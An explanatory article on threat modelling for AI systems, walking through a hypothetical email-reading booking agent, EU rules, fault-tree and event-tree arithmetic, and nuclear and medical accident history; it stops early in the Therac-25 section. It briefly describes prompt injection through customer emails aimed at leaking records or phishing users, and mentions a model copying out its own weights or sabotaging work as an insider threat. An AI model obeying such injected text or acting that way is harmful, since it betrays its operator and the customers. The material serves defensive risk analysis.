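# Threat modelling for AI systems: fault trees, attack surfaces and attacker capability

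## What a threat model of an AI system contains

Threat modelling means working out, before any harm occurs, how a system could fail or how someone could attack it, and which of those routes to block first. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, by which route, and what harm would follow. Software security teams shaped the practice around programs with known code paths and predictable inputs, as Microsoft recounts in *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have their own tradition of calculating how likely a complex system is to fail, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) dates to the mid-twentieth century.

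AI systems don't fit neatly into either tradition. A generative model can return different outputs for the same input, so a team has to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe failures, instead of following a single execution path as it could with conventional software.

Much of a threat model comes from three methods. A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted outcome back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Attack surface analysis lists the points where an attacker can put data into a system, get data out of it or act on it. Capability assessment grades what an attacker can do.

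All of them serve a short set of questions. Adam Shostack introduced these in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, according to Tufts University, and in 2020 a group of practitioners, researchers and writers that included him built the Threat Modeling Manifesto around them. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* they run as follows:

1. "What are we working on?" The team maps the system as it actually runs, which often differs from the design documents.
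2. "What can go wrong?" The team looks for failures, attacks and the routes by which each could happen.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" Someone decides which routes to close, which to watch and which to live with.
4. "Did we do a good enough job?" The team checks its answers, and goes back to them when the system changes.

### The booking assistant

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies these questions to a hypothetical small business. A solo developer runs an online booking platform for other companies and hands much of the daily work to an agent, an AI system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The agent is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the developer's own workstation. The researchers based the scenario on OpenClaw's documented capabilities and default settings, and added an email plugin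 because many users install one.

The developer uses Telegram, a chat application, to give the agent tasks such as checking the latest sign-ups, finding out why a customer is getting errors and putting a fix on the test site. The agent reads customers' support emails through the plugin and answers them on the developer's behalf. It can also run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), control a web browser, read and edit files, send messages and search a long-term memory. Its working folder holds the product's source code, the deployment scripts and a file with the credentials for the live database and the keys to outside services.

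That database matters most because the website, the payment program and the reporting dashboard all depend on it, and it is the business's only authoritative record of its customers, bookings and invoices. The agent can read and write to it through shell commands, which nobody has to confirm before they run. The sandbox, a sealed environment that would limit what those commands can touch, is off, which is OpenClaw's default.

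### The parts of the system

This inventory needs to list seven parts separately instead of calling them all "the model", because an attacker reaches each part differently and each fails in its own way.

- **Training data** is the material from which a model learns. Anyone who can tamper with it can change the model before a customer ever uses it.
- **Weights** are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Whoever copies them has the model. The booking assistant runs on Anthropic's Claude, which it reaches over the internet with a key, so the developer controls neither the weights nor the training data.
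- **The system prompt** is the set of instructions and background information that a model receives before a user's interaction begins.
- **Retrieval** is the step that looks up documents or records and places them in the model's input. For the booking assistant, emails, web pages and database results play this part.
- **Memory** is what the agent stores in one session and reads back in another. A false entry can therefore go on influencing the agent long after the conversation that produced it.
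- **Tools** are the programs through which the agent acts: here the shell, the browser, the file editor and the messaging functions.
- **A reviewing model** is a second model that checks the inputs, outputs or planned actions of the first. The booking set-up includes none.

Many failures may arise between these parts. Microsoft treats the assembly of the prompt, where instructions, memory and retrieved text are combined, as a security boundary. It reports that many teams see more failures in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries, though it gives no figures. The booking assistant shows why this is plausible, because a stranger's email and the developer's instructions end up in the same stream of text and the model has to work out which to obey.

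### Assets, hazards, vulnerabilities, threat sources and risk

An *asset* is anything whose loss, exposure or corruption would matter. Van hamme and colleagues count seven in the booking business: the credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the conversation history and memory, the agent itself, the live database and the platform's end users. The end users are included because the agent writes to them in the developer's name, and an attacker who took it over could use their trust in the developer to trick them into giving up their passwords. Microsoft also treats less tangible things as assets, such as users' trust and the correctness of outputs, and thinks teams often under-protect them.

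A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, even if nobody intends it. An agent's unrestricted write access to live bookings is one example. A *vulnerability* is a weakness through which harm can start or spread. The booking assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, because an email may contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction. The developer cannot simply remove this vulnerability, since the assistant's job is to read emails from strangers.

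A *threat source* is the person, group, accident or system behaviour from which a harm starts. Van hamme and colleagues take their categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guide distinguishes accidental sources from adversarial ones, which range from lone individuals to nation-states. Analysts describe an adversary by capability, intent and choice of target. An accident has none of these, so they ask how likely it is and how far its effects could reach. Van hamme and colleagues then discard any source that lacks either a credible motive or a path to the system. For the booking business they keep a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider who plants text on web pages, and accident. They include accident because the agent acts without confirmation, so if the model misreads a routine request, it can cancel bookings that customers have already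 paid for.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two official definitions of *risk*. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes beneficial effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The safety definition suits threat modelling better because threat modelling methods such as fault trees are used to analyse harmful outcomes.

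Assessors often rank risks by multiplying probability by severity. Microsoft objects to this because a behaviour that appears once in a million interactions can appear thousands of times a day in a global service, so a low likelihood gives false reassurance. Microsoft would rank risks by severity and use likelihood only to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. The warning is sound, but the problem seems to be the unit of probability more than the multiplication. A threat model needs to state whether a probability is per interaction, per day or per some other unit. If a behaviour occurs once in a million interactions, it will occur about 3,000 times a day in a service with three billion daily interactions, and that daily frequency is the figure to multiply by severity. In an agent that handles fifty requests a day, the same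 behaviour would occur about once in 55 years.

### Threats to the system and threats from it

People who work on AI use "threat modelling" in two senses. In computer security, the aim is to protect the system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto describes the work as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. In frontier risk management, which deals with the most capable general-purpose models, the aim is to protect society from harm that the AI system causes or makes possible. These threat models describe how a criminal group might use an AI model to mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or how humans might lose control of a model.

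The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines "systemic risk modelling" as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. Its glossary notes that many people call this threat modelling, but that the Code avoids the term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Systemic risks are, roughly, those specific to the most capable models and able to spread widely. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

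The two kinds of work differ in how much the analyst has to examine outside the system. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a support email to obtain other customers' records. The developer can study that threat on a diagram of the booking system, because nearly every step takes place inside it. Suppose instead that a user asks the underlying model for help breaking into a hospital's network. Nobody has attacked the model, which may be working as its maker built it. Whether harm follows depends mostly on the user's other skills and the hospital's defences, and the model's maker can observe very little of either.

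Still, one kind of threat can turn into the other. A thief who steals a model's weights has breached security, and can then use the model without its maker's safeguards. On a smaller scale, an attacker who takes over the booking assistant can use it against the platform's customers. A model can also be both an asset and a threat source. Samwald and colleagues list the model among possible insider threats, with measures against a model that copies out its own weights or sabotages work.

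### Which question each method answers

All three methods belong mainly under "What can go wrong?", and they divide that question between them.

| Method | Starting point | Question | In the booking business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One unwanted outcome | Which combinations of causes would produce it? | What has to happen together for paid bookings to disappear? |
| Attack surface analysis | A map of the system | Where can an outsider put data in, take data out or trigger an action? | Which emails, web pages and files reach the agent, and where can it send things? |
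| Capability assessment | A threat source | Could this attacker complete this route? | What could a malicious customer manage, and what would take a better-equipped competitor? |

Fault trees, lists of entry points and grades of attacker capability each leave out something that another supplies. A fault tree can include accidents, which the other methods don't naturally cover, but it doesn't show who has the skill to bring about each cause. A list of entry points shows where an attack could begin, but not whether it would lead to anything serious. A grade of an attacker's capability is of little use without a particular attack route to compare it with.

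The methods also help with the remaining questions. Attack surface analysis forces a team to answer "What are we working on?", because the team cannot list entry points on a system it has not mapped. A fault tree helps the team choose a fix by showing which single change would block several routes at once. Whether the job was good enough depends on the attacker the team had in mind, since protection that stops a bored customer may not delay an intelligence service for long.

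### The legal duty to model risk

The law now requires this work of a few companies. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could begin to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice is voluntary. Providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, but the European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. Its list of signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

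That chapter applies to very few firms. Its chairs assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk obligations, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The booking developer is not one of them, because the chapter covers providers of models and not those who build systems on top. Providers should still consider the software into which others will integrate their models, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, and an agent with a shell and a live database is now foreseeable.

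Under the Code, a signatory writes scenarios for each systemic risk, models the pathways, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and reports the results to the EU's AI Office before it places the model on the market. Measure 3.3 requires "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" but names none. In the neighbouring measure on model evaluations, Samwald and colleagues do list examples, including benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much a model helps people. The Code is also far more specific about attackers. Signatories must state which threat actors their security should withstand, and the definition of a non-state external threat extends to a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million, and major attack infrastructure of its own, but no existing access to the target.

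The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods, and its glossary defines the phrase as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", although Jackson and colleagues write that the Code leaves it undefined. After a workshop with 22 experts, they reported that the field has no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, or on what best practice should involve. A provider therefore has to go beyond a standard that the field has not agreed on. It also has wide freedom in how to express the result, since the Code accepts a probability distribution, a risk matrix or a single word such as "moderate".

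According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), the EU AI Act and the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit all call for developers to assess systemic risks but leave the method largely open. A developer can try to satisfy both laws with one document. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, drafted such a document, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. METR cautioned that the draft might not fully comply and said it did not believe the document was state-of-the-art.

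The lack of agreement has a technical cause as well as a legal one. Methods from nuclear power and aerospace work best when engineers can specify and bound the ways a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this condition does not hold for frontier AI, which has general-purpose capabilities and operates in open-ended surroundings. They compare two approaches, one that estimates risk scenario by scenario and one that uses networks of conditional probabilities to set thresholds, and find that both have open questions that must be resolved before anyone could use them at scale. Their argument applies most strongly to a model that millions of people use for purposes its maker never considered. The booking business is easier to model because its developer can list every tool, credential and data store the agent can reach, though not everything a customer might write to it.

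## How a fault tree is built and calculated

Engineers developed fault tree analysis for machines whose parts they could list. Bell Laboratories introduced it in 1962 to assess the safety of a missile launch control system, according to *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a short guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The missile was the Minuteman, which the US Air Force kept ready to launch at short notice, so engineers had to assess the risk of an accidental launch before one happened.

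The Minuteman analysts drew only three trees: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for accidental ignition of the motor, and one for what they called a "fault launch". Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) say in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, that these three trees gave a complete overview of a complex system. They use the case to argue that engineers should model failure rather than success. It is easier to agree that a crashed aircraft has failed than to agree on whether one that flies slower than planned is a success.

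Boeing began designing civil aircraft with fault trees in 1966, according to CSIRO. From 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) taught the method to more than 200 staff and contractors. The course became a textbook, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), because much of the material existed nowhere else in writing. The NASA handbook updates that book. Both the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration now require fault trees (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023, *PFL*).

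### From the top event to the basic events

The analyst first chooses the top event, the unwanted outcome at the root of the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues report "a surprising number of cases" in which the analyst chose the wrong one, often without having checked it with the decision-maker. "The booking assistant makes a mistake" would be useless as a top event, because it covers everything from a typing error to the loss of the database. A workable version is: "While carrying out one request, the assistant cancels at least one paid booking that the developer did not mean to cancel." This wording defines what counts as the event and sets one request as the unit for every later probability.

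The analyst also decides where to draw the system's boundary. Vesely and colleagues use a telephone as an example. If the complaint is that the bell is too quiet to hear from another room, the analyst can include only the telephone. If the complaint is static on the line, the analyst also has to include the cables outside. For the cancelled bookings, the boundary includes the assistant, the database and the developer who approves commands. It excludes Anthropic's data centres, since an outage there would stop the assistant from working but wouldn't make it cancel anything.

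The analyst next looks for immediate causes, the nearest events that are both necessary and sufficient for the event above them in the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this the "Think Small" rule. If no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The analyst splits the problem into these two causes before moving one step up the pipe, rather than jumping straight to the water company having shut off the supply.

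Tracing a failure back in small steps prevents omissions. If a receiver gets no signal from a device, an analyst who immediately writes "the device had no input" misses the case in which the device had an input but failed to pass it on. Similarly, the immediate cause of a mistakenly cancelled booking is that a wrong command reached the database and ran. That requires both a wrong command and the failure of whatever should have stopped it, and the explanation "the model hallucinated" omits the failure to stop it.

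Gates join the causes to the event above them. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs to occur, while an AND gate needs all of them. The inputs to an OR gate are more specific versions of the event above. For example, "the query was wrong" is one way for "the command was wrong" to be true. The inputs to an AND gate instead cause the event only in combination.

Fault trees can also include a few special gates. A combination gate requires a set number of its inputs to occur, such as two out of three, and would suit a system in which three reviewing models vote on each command. A priority AND gate requires its inputs to occur in a particular order. CSIRO lists the difficulty of representing time among the method's drawbacks, and NASA's handbook has a chapter on "dynamic" fault trees, which have their own gates for sequences and spare parts. Outside those dynamic trees, every special gate is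 a variant of AND or OR, and the booking tree needs only those two basic gates.

Under the "No Miracles" rule, if a component's normal operation would propagate a fault, the analyst must assume that the component works normally. For example, a database that receives a valid but mistaken deletion command is assumed to carry it out. The database might happen to crash at that moment and save the bookings, but the analyst can't count on that.

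Stamatelatos and colleagues also sort faults into three categories that serve as a checklist. A reviewing model would have a *primary* fault if it passed a wrong command of a kind it ought to handle. A *secondary* fault arises when conditions exceed what the component was designed for, such as when the command is too long for the reviewing model to read in full. In a *command* fault, the component works properly but on a wrong signal, as when the reviewing model receives a garbled version of the developer's request and correctly finds that the command matches that version. A team that asks only whether the reviewing model is accurate enough will probably miss command faults.

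The branches end in basic events, the causes that the analyst does not break down further. A valve, for example, has over a hundred parts, and a tree that listed them all would need failure data that hardly anyone has. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise stopping where good data exist, provided the tree is deep enough to show anything that several components depend on. For a language model, this means stopping quite early. A developer can count how often the assistant writes a faulty query, but breaking that event down into what happened among the model's weights would make the tree larger without adding usable numbers.

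### A tree for the cancelled bookings

The booking business as described so far has no reviewing model, and the assistant's shell commands run without confirmation. Suppose the developer adds both safeguards. Every command that would change the live database now goes to a reviewing model, which compares it with the developer's request. Commands that pass then appear in Telegram for the developer to approve.

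The developer then asks the assistant to delete pending bookings, meaning those that customers began but never paid for. The assistant may understand the request but write a query that selects old bookings without requiring that payment is missing. Or it may take "pending" to mean every booking that has not yet taken place, and write a correct query for the wrong task. In either case, the query deletes paid bookings only if both checks miss the error.

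```
Assistant cancels paid bookings by mistake
└── AND
    ├── Assistant prepares a wrong cancellation command
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Q: query omits a condition           0.002
    │       └── M: assistant misreads instruction    0.001
    ├── R: reviewing model misses the error          0.2
    └── D: developer misses the error                0.3
```

All four probabilities are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Those for Q and M are per request, averaged over all the developer's requests, including those unrelated to bookings. The reviewing model passes one in five of the wrong commands it sees (0.2), and the developer would approve three in ten if shown every wrong command (0.3).

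### Reducing the tree to minimal cut sets

A tree shows how its author reasoned, and two careful people can draw different trees for the same system. Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, reduces both to the same list of causes. With "+" for OR and "·" for AND, the top event T in the booking tree is:

T = (Q + M) · R · D

As in ordinary algebra, the bracket multiplies out:

T = (Q · R · D) + (M · R · D)

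The tree has two minimal cut sets. Paid bookings disappear if the query omits a condition and both checks miss it, or if the assistant misreads the instruction and both checks miss it.

Nicoletti and colleagues give a more formal definition. Each basic event has the value 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. These values pass up the tree through the gates. An OR gate takes the value 1 if at least one input is 1, and an AND gate does so only if every input is 1. A *cut set* is any combination of basic events that gives the top event the value 1, and it is minimal if no smaller combination within it would do the same. Four basic events can combine in sixteen ways, and the bookings disappear in three of them: Q with R and D, M with R and D, and all four events at once. The last is not minimal, because the bookings would still disappear if either Q or M were removed.

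Most of the simplification in larger trees comes from two rules of Boolean algebra. First, an event combined with itself equals that event, so a cause that appears on several branches counts only once in each cut set. Second, a cut set that contains a smaller cut set can be removed, because the smaller one is enough to cause the top event.

The list is useful even without numbers. Analysts first look for minimal cut sets with only one event, because each is a single point of failure. The booking tree has none. Without the two safeguards, the formula would be T = Q + M, and either error alone could destroy bookings. By adding the safeguards, the developer turned two single points of failure into two sets of three events, which is an improvement even if every figure in the tree is wrong.

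The same algebra also gives the ways to prevent the top event, which engineers call minimal *path sets*. There are three here, because the top event cannot happen if the reviewing model never misses such an error, if the developer never misses one, or if both Q and M are eliminated. Fixing the queries alone is not enough, because misread instructions could still cause the top event.

Analysing large systems requires software. Some trees have produced more than a million minimal cut sets, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, and programs commonly discard those whose probability falls below a cut-off such as one in a trillion. An alternative technique, the binary decision diagram, converts the tree into yes-or-no branches that never overlap, which gives an exact probability. It provides less information about which combinations of causes matter most, so the handbook recommends using both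 methods.

### From cut sets to a probability

For an OR gate with two inputs, the exact formula is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction is there because adding the two probabilities counts the cases in which both events occur twice. For an AND gate:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A and B are independent, the occurrence of one has no bearing on the other, and the last term is simply P(B). The probability of a minimal cut set is then the product of the probabilities of its events:

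- Q · R · D: 0.002 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00012
- M · R · D: 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00006

Most fault tree programs add the cut sets together and ignore their overlap. This is the *rare-event approximation*, and it gives 0.00018 per request, or roughly one request in 5,600. The exact calculation removes the cases in which Q and M both occur:

(0.002 + 0.001 − 0.002 × 0.001) × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00017988

The approximation is too high by less than a tenth of one per cent. It can never be too low, so any error is on the cautious side. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate as long as the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1, and they advise a better method if the cut sets add up to more than 0.1. For example, two independent causes that each have a probability of 0.5 add up to 1, which would make the event certain, but the exact probability is 0.75. In the booking tree, R and D are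 both above 0.1, but the approximation is still accurate because they only multiply the other terms. The cut sets overlap only when Q and M happen in the same request, which is very rare.

At fifty requests a day, the assistant handles 2,000 in forty days. The expected number of events is 2,000 × 0.00018 = 0.36. This is an average and not a probability, and over 10,000 requests it would rise to 1.8. The chance of at least one event in 2,000 requests is:

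1 − (1 − 0.00018)^2,000 ≈ 0.30

So the developer has about a 30% chance of losing paid bookings within six weeks, even with two safeguards. Without the safeguards, the probability per request would be 0.003, and the developer could expect six such losses in the same period.

Engineers usually calculate the input probabilities from failure rates. If a pump fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the sources of such rates, with records of the same component on actual missions first and standard reliability handbooks last. No such handbook exists for AI agents, and a new version of the model may make last month's records obsolete.

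The developer could run test requests on a copy of the database and count the errors, but estimating a small probability takes many tests. Even 1,500 requests without a single faulty query would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is below about 0.002. The final result should reflect this uncertainty. If the probability of Q could be anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.008, the chance of losing paid bookings in 2,000 requests ranges from 16% to 66%. Analysts with more time give every input a range of plausible values, use a computer to draw from those ranges 10,000 times or more, and report the spread of the results.

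### Ranking the causes

Having found the risk too high, the developer can use importance measures to decide what to fix. They show how much each basic event affects the top event's probability. The *Fussell-Vesely* measure is the share of that probability that comes from cut sets containing the basic event. For the faulty query it is 0.00012 ÷ 0.00018, or two thirds. The *Birnbaum* measure is the top event's probability if the basic event is certain, minus its probability if the basic event is impossible. The top event would have a probability of 0.06 if the query always omitted a condition and 0.00006 if it never did, so the measure is 0.05994.

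| Cause | Probability (invented) | Fussell-Vesely | Birnbaum | Top event if the cause were half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model misses the error | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |
| Developer misses the error | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.0006 | 0.00009 |
| Query omits a condition | 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.0599 | 0.00012 |
| Assistant misreads instruction | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.0599 | 0.00015 |

The two measures rank the causes in nearly opposite orders. Birnbaum's measure gives the change in the top event's probability per unit change in the cause's probability, regardless of how likely the cause is. Q and M score highly because a wrong command has to pass only two checks to reach the database, and both can miss errors. But Q has a probability of only 0.002, so it can't be reduced by much. The reviewing model misses one error in five, so its failure probability can be reduced far more.

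Fussell-Vesely is the better guide here to where effort should go. Both checks score 1 because they appear in every cut set, and halving either miss rate halves the risk. Of the two, the reviewing model has the higher Birnbaum figure, since lowering its miss rate by one percentage point reduces the risk 1.5 times as much as lowering the developer's by the same amount. The full ranking is therefore the reviewing model, the developer, the faulty query and the misread instruction.

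Stamatelatos and colleagues describe another measure, *risk achievement worth*, which is the increase in the top event's probability if a cause becomes certain. It is most useful for contingency planning. If the reviewing model went offline and commands passed through unreviewed, the risk per request would rise fivefold to 0.0009. If the developer began approving everything without reading it, the risk would rise to 0.0006. The assistant could remove the larger of these dangers by not changing the database while the reviewing model is unavailable.

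No importance measure includes the cost or difficulty of a fix. Halving the reviewing model's miss rate may be hard, while adding a few lines of ordinary code to reject any bulk cancellation that lacks a payment condition may be easy. If that code worked perfectly, it would eliminate Q and reduce the risk to 0.00006. That is lower than halving either check's miss rate would achieve, even though Q ranks third in importance.

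Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability. The events' importances also tended to fall into groups that differed by factors of ten or more, so the ranking held up even where the data were poor. The booking tree, with only four events, is too small to show this pattern.

### Event trees

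A fault tree runs backwards from an outcome, while an event tree runs forwards from an *initiating event* and branches at each point where a safeguard either works or fails. In the booking business, the initiating event is the assistant preparing a wrong cancellation command, which has a probability of about 0.003 per request.

| What the reviewing model does | What the developer does | Outcome | Probability per request | Expected in 2,000 requests |
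|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the command | – | No harm | 0.003 × 0.8 = 0.0024 | 4.8 |
| Misses the error | Stops the command | No harm | 0.003 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.00042 | 0.84 |
| Misses the error | Misses the error | Paid bookings cancelled | 0.003 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00018 | 0.36 |

The last row repeats the fault tree's result. The other rows describe near misses, which the fault tree leaves out because nothing bad happens in them. The developer can use these near misses to check the estimates. If the invented figures were right, the reviewing model would block about five wrong cancellations in forty days. If it blocked twenty, the developer would know that the estimate for the assistant's errors was too low, quite possibly before any customer had lost a booking.

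Each branch of an event tree needs a probability, and where no direct data exist, the analyst builds a fault tree to calculate it. Here, a small fault tree with one OR gate gives the probability of the initiating event as Q + M. Another could break down "reviewing model misses the error" into the kinds of fault described earlier. Every path through the event tree is in effect an AND gate, since the initiating event and everything after it on that path must all happen. An OR gate joins the paths that lead to the same outcome. Each branch's probability must be conditional on the events before it, so the developer's branch needs the miss rate for wrong commands that the reviewing model has already passed. Using 0.3 there assumes that these are no harder to spot than other wrong commands, though they may well be.

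Together the two kinds of tree form the core of *probabilistic risk assessment*, which the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied to American nuclear power plants. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that an assessment of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees. They recommend working in both directions, since working backward keeps analysts focused on the outcome that matters, while working forward is more likely to reveal outcomes that nobody had thought to put at the top of a tree. An event tree can also continue past the point where the fault tree stops. For the cancelled bookings, it can include whether a recent backup exists and whether the developer notices the loss before customers arrive for their appointments, which will determine whether the cancellations are a nuisance or end the business.

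### The assumptions behind the result

The figure of 0.00018 relies on the analyst having thought of every important cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a fault tree covers only the faults its author considers realistic. The booking tree has no branch for prompt injection through a customer's email. Adding one would give the OR gate a third input, create a third minimal cut set and raise the total. An implausibly low probability is often a sign of such a gap. The handbook describes probabilities of one in a billion or lower as fictitious, and as evidence that the analyst has missed a more likely route.

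Each event must also have just two states, happening or not happening, which suits a relay that closes or stays open. Stamatelatos and colleagues admit that even a half-open valve is awkward to represent. An AI system produces many more intermediate cases. A faulty query might cancel one paid booking or four thousand, and a reviewing model might express mild doubt about a command but still approve it. The analyst can draw a line, for example by counting any approval as a miss, or can draw separate trees for small and large losses. CSIRO counts the need for a new tree for every top event as another drawback, and it is one reason a full analysis of an AI system soon becomes laborious.

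Multiplying 0.2 by 0.3 assumes that the two checks fail independently, so that the developer is no more likely to miss an error when the reviewing model has missed it. This assumption is often false when both checks rely on the same information. Scaling from one request to 2,000 similarly assumes that requests fail independently of one another over time. If the assistant saves a faulty query and reuses it, cancellations will cluster. The expected number of events remains 0.36 as long as the average probability per request is unchanged, but the chance of at least one falls below 30% because more of the events occur in the same weeks.

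Finally, no event may be its own cause. Nicoletti and colleagues define a fault tree as having connections that never form a loop. The booking assistant does contain a loop, because it may misread an instruction, store the wrong interpretation in its long-term memory and read it back the next day, which makes it more likely to misread the next instruction. Engineers meet the same problem when a controller and an engine send each other signals. Stamatelatos and colleagues cut the loop by counting only the other component's internal failures when the analyst traces a bad signal back to it. For the assistant, this would mean treating "memory already contains a false entry" as a basic event with its own probability at the start of each request. The analyst can then calculate the tree, but it no longer shows how one false entry leads to the next.

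## What accidents taught engineers about fault trees

The booking tree's risk estimate of about one request in 5,600 holds only if its four basic events include every cause that matters. Engineers made the same assumption about nuclear reactors, radiotherapy machines and airliners, and later accidents showed several ways it can be wrong.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate how likely an American power reactor was to melt its core. No commercial reactor had ever done so, so analysts had to calculate the probability from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Stephen Hanauer, one of the Commission's advisers, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

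The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which most engineers call WASH-1400 after its report number, took sixty people under Norman Rasmussen of MIT three years and about $4 million. The team used event trees for thousands of possible accidents and fault trees for the safety systems to estimate that a single reactor would have one core melt per 20,000 years of operation. For the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980, that came to one chance in 200 per year. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way, or between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. It admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would significantly change the total.

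The NRC later asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. They couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain the range around it was too narrow. Rasmussen's team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated probability of one kind of melt by a factor of ten, and many other reactors lacked it. The team also based some failure distributions on only a few data points. Other errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. In particular, the team didn't account for operators' ability to improvise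 during an accident, as the crew at Browns Ferry in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* was less critical of the probabilities, concluding that they were most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. But it still found the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues held that no fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead whether the missing accidents could at least double the total risk, and they disagreed. Some argued that several hundred reactor-years of operation should by then have revealed any important type of accident missing from the study. Some admitted to a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

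Six months later, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. The reactor shut down as designed, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. They also concluded from their instruments that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. About half the core melted. The containment building stayed intact, and little radioactivity escaped.

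Rasmussen's team had considered this type of accident. WASH-1400 ranked shutdowns after a disturbance, small coolant leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation neglected them. Three Mile Island combined all three. The fault trees dealt poorly with the reason for the human error. Analysts of the period mostly modelled operators who forgot a step or acted too late. But the Three Mile Island crew deliberately cut back a working safety system because the instruments misled them about the reactor's state.

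A similar accident had nearly happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. A year later, Lewis and colleagues considered whether early signs of an unlisted accident had appeared, and wrote that any such signs had "so far escaped recognition".

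A single accident was not enough to refute WASH-1400's probability estimate. If American reactors had accumulated roughly 500 reactor-years by then, the report's central estimate implied a 2.5% chance of at least one core melt, and its upper limit implied about 12%. The accident therefore counts more against the central estimate than against the upper limit, and only if a partial melt counts as a melt. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the method, and says that probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major role in its regulation, alongside engineering judgement.

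### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours in two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target, and a metal filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

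The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of them with software checks, as the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices*.

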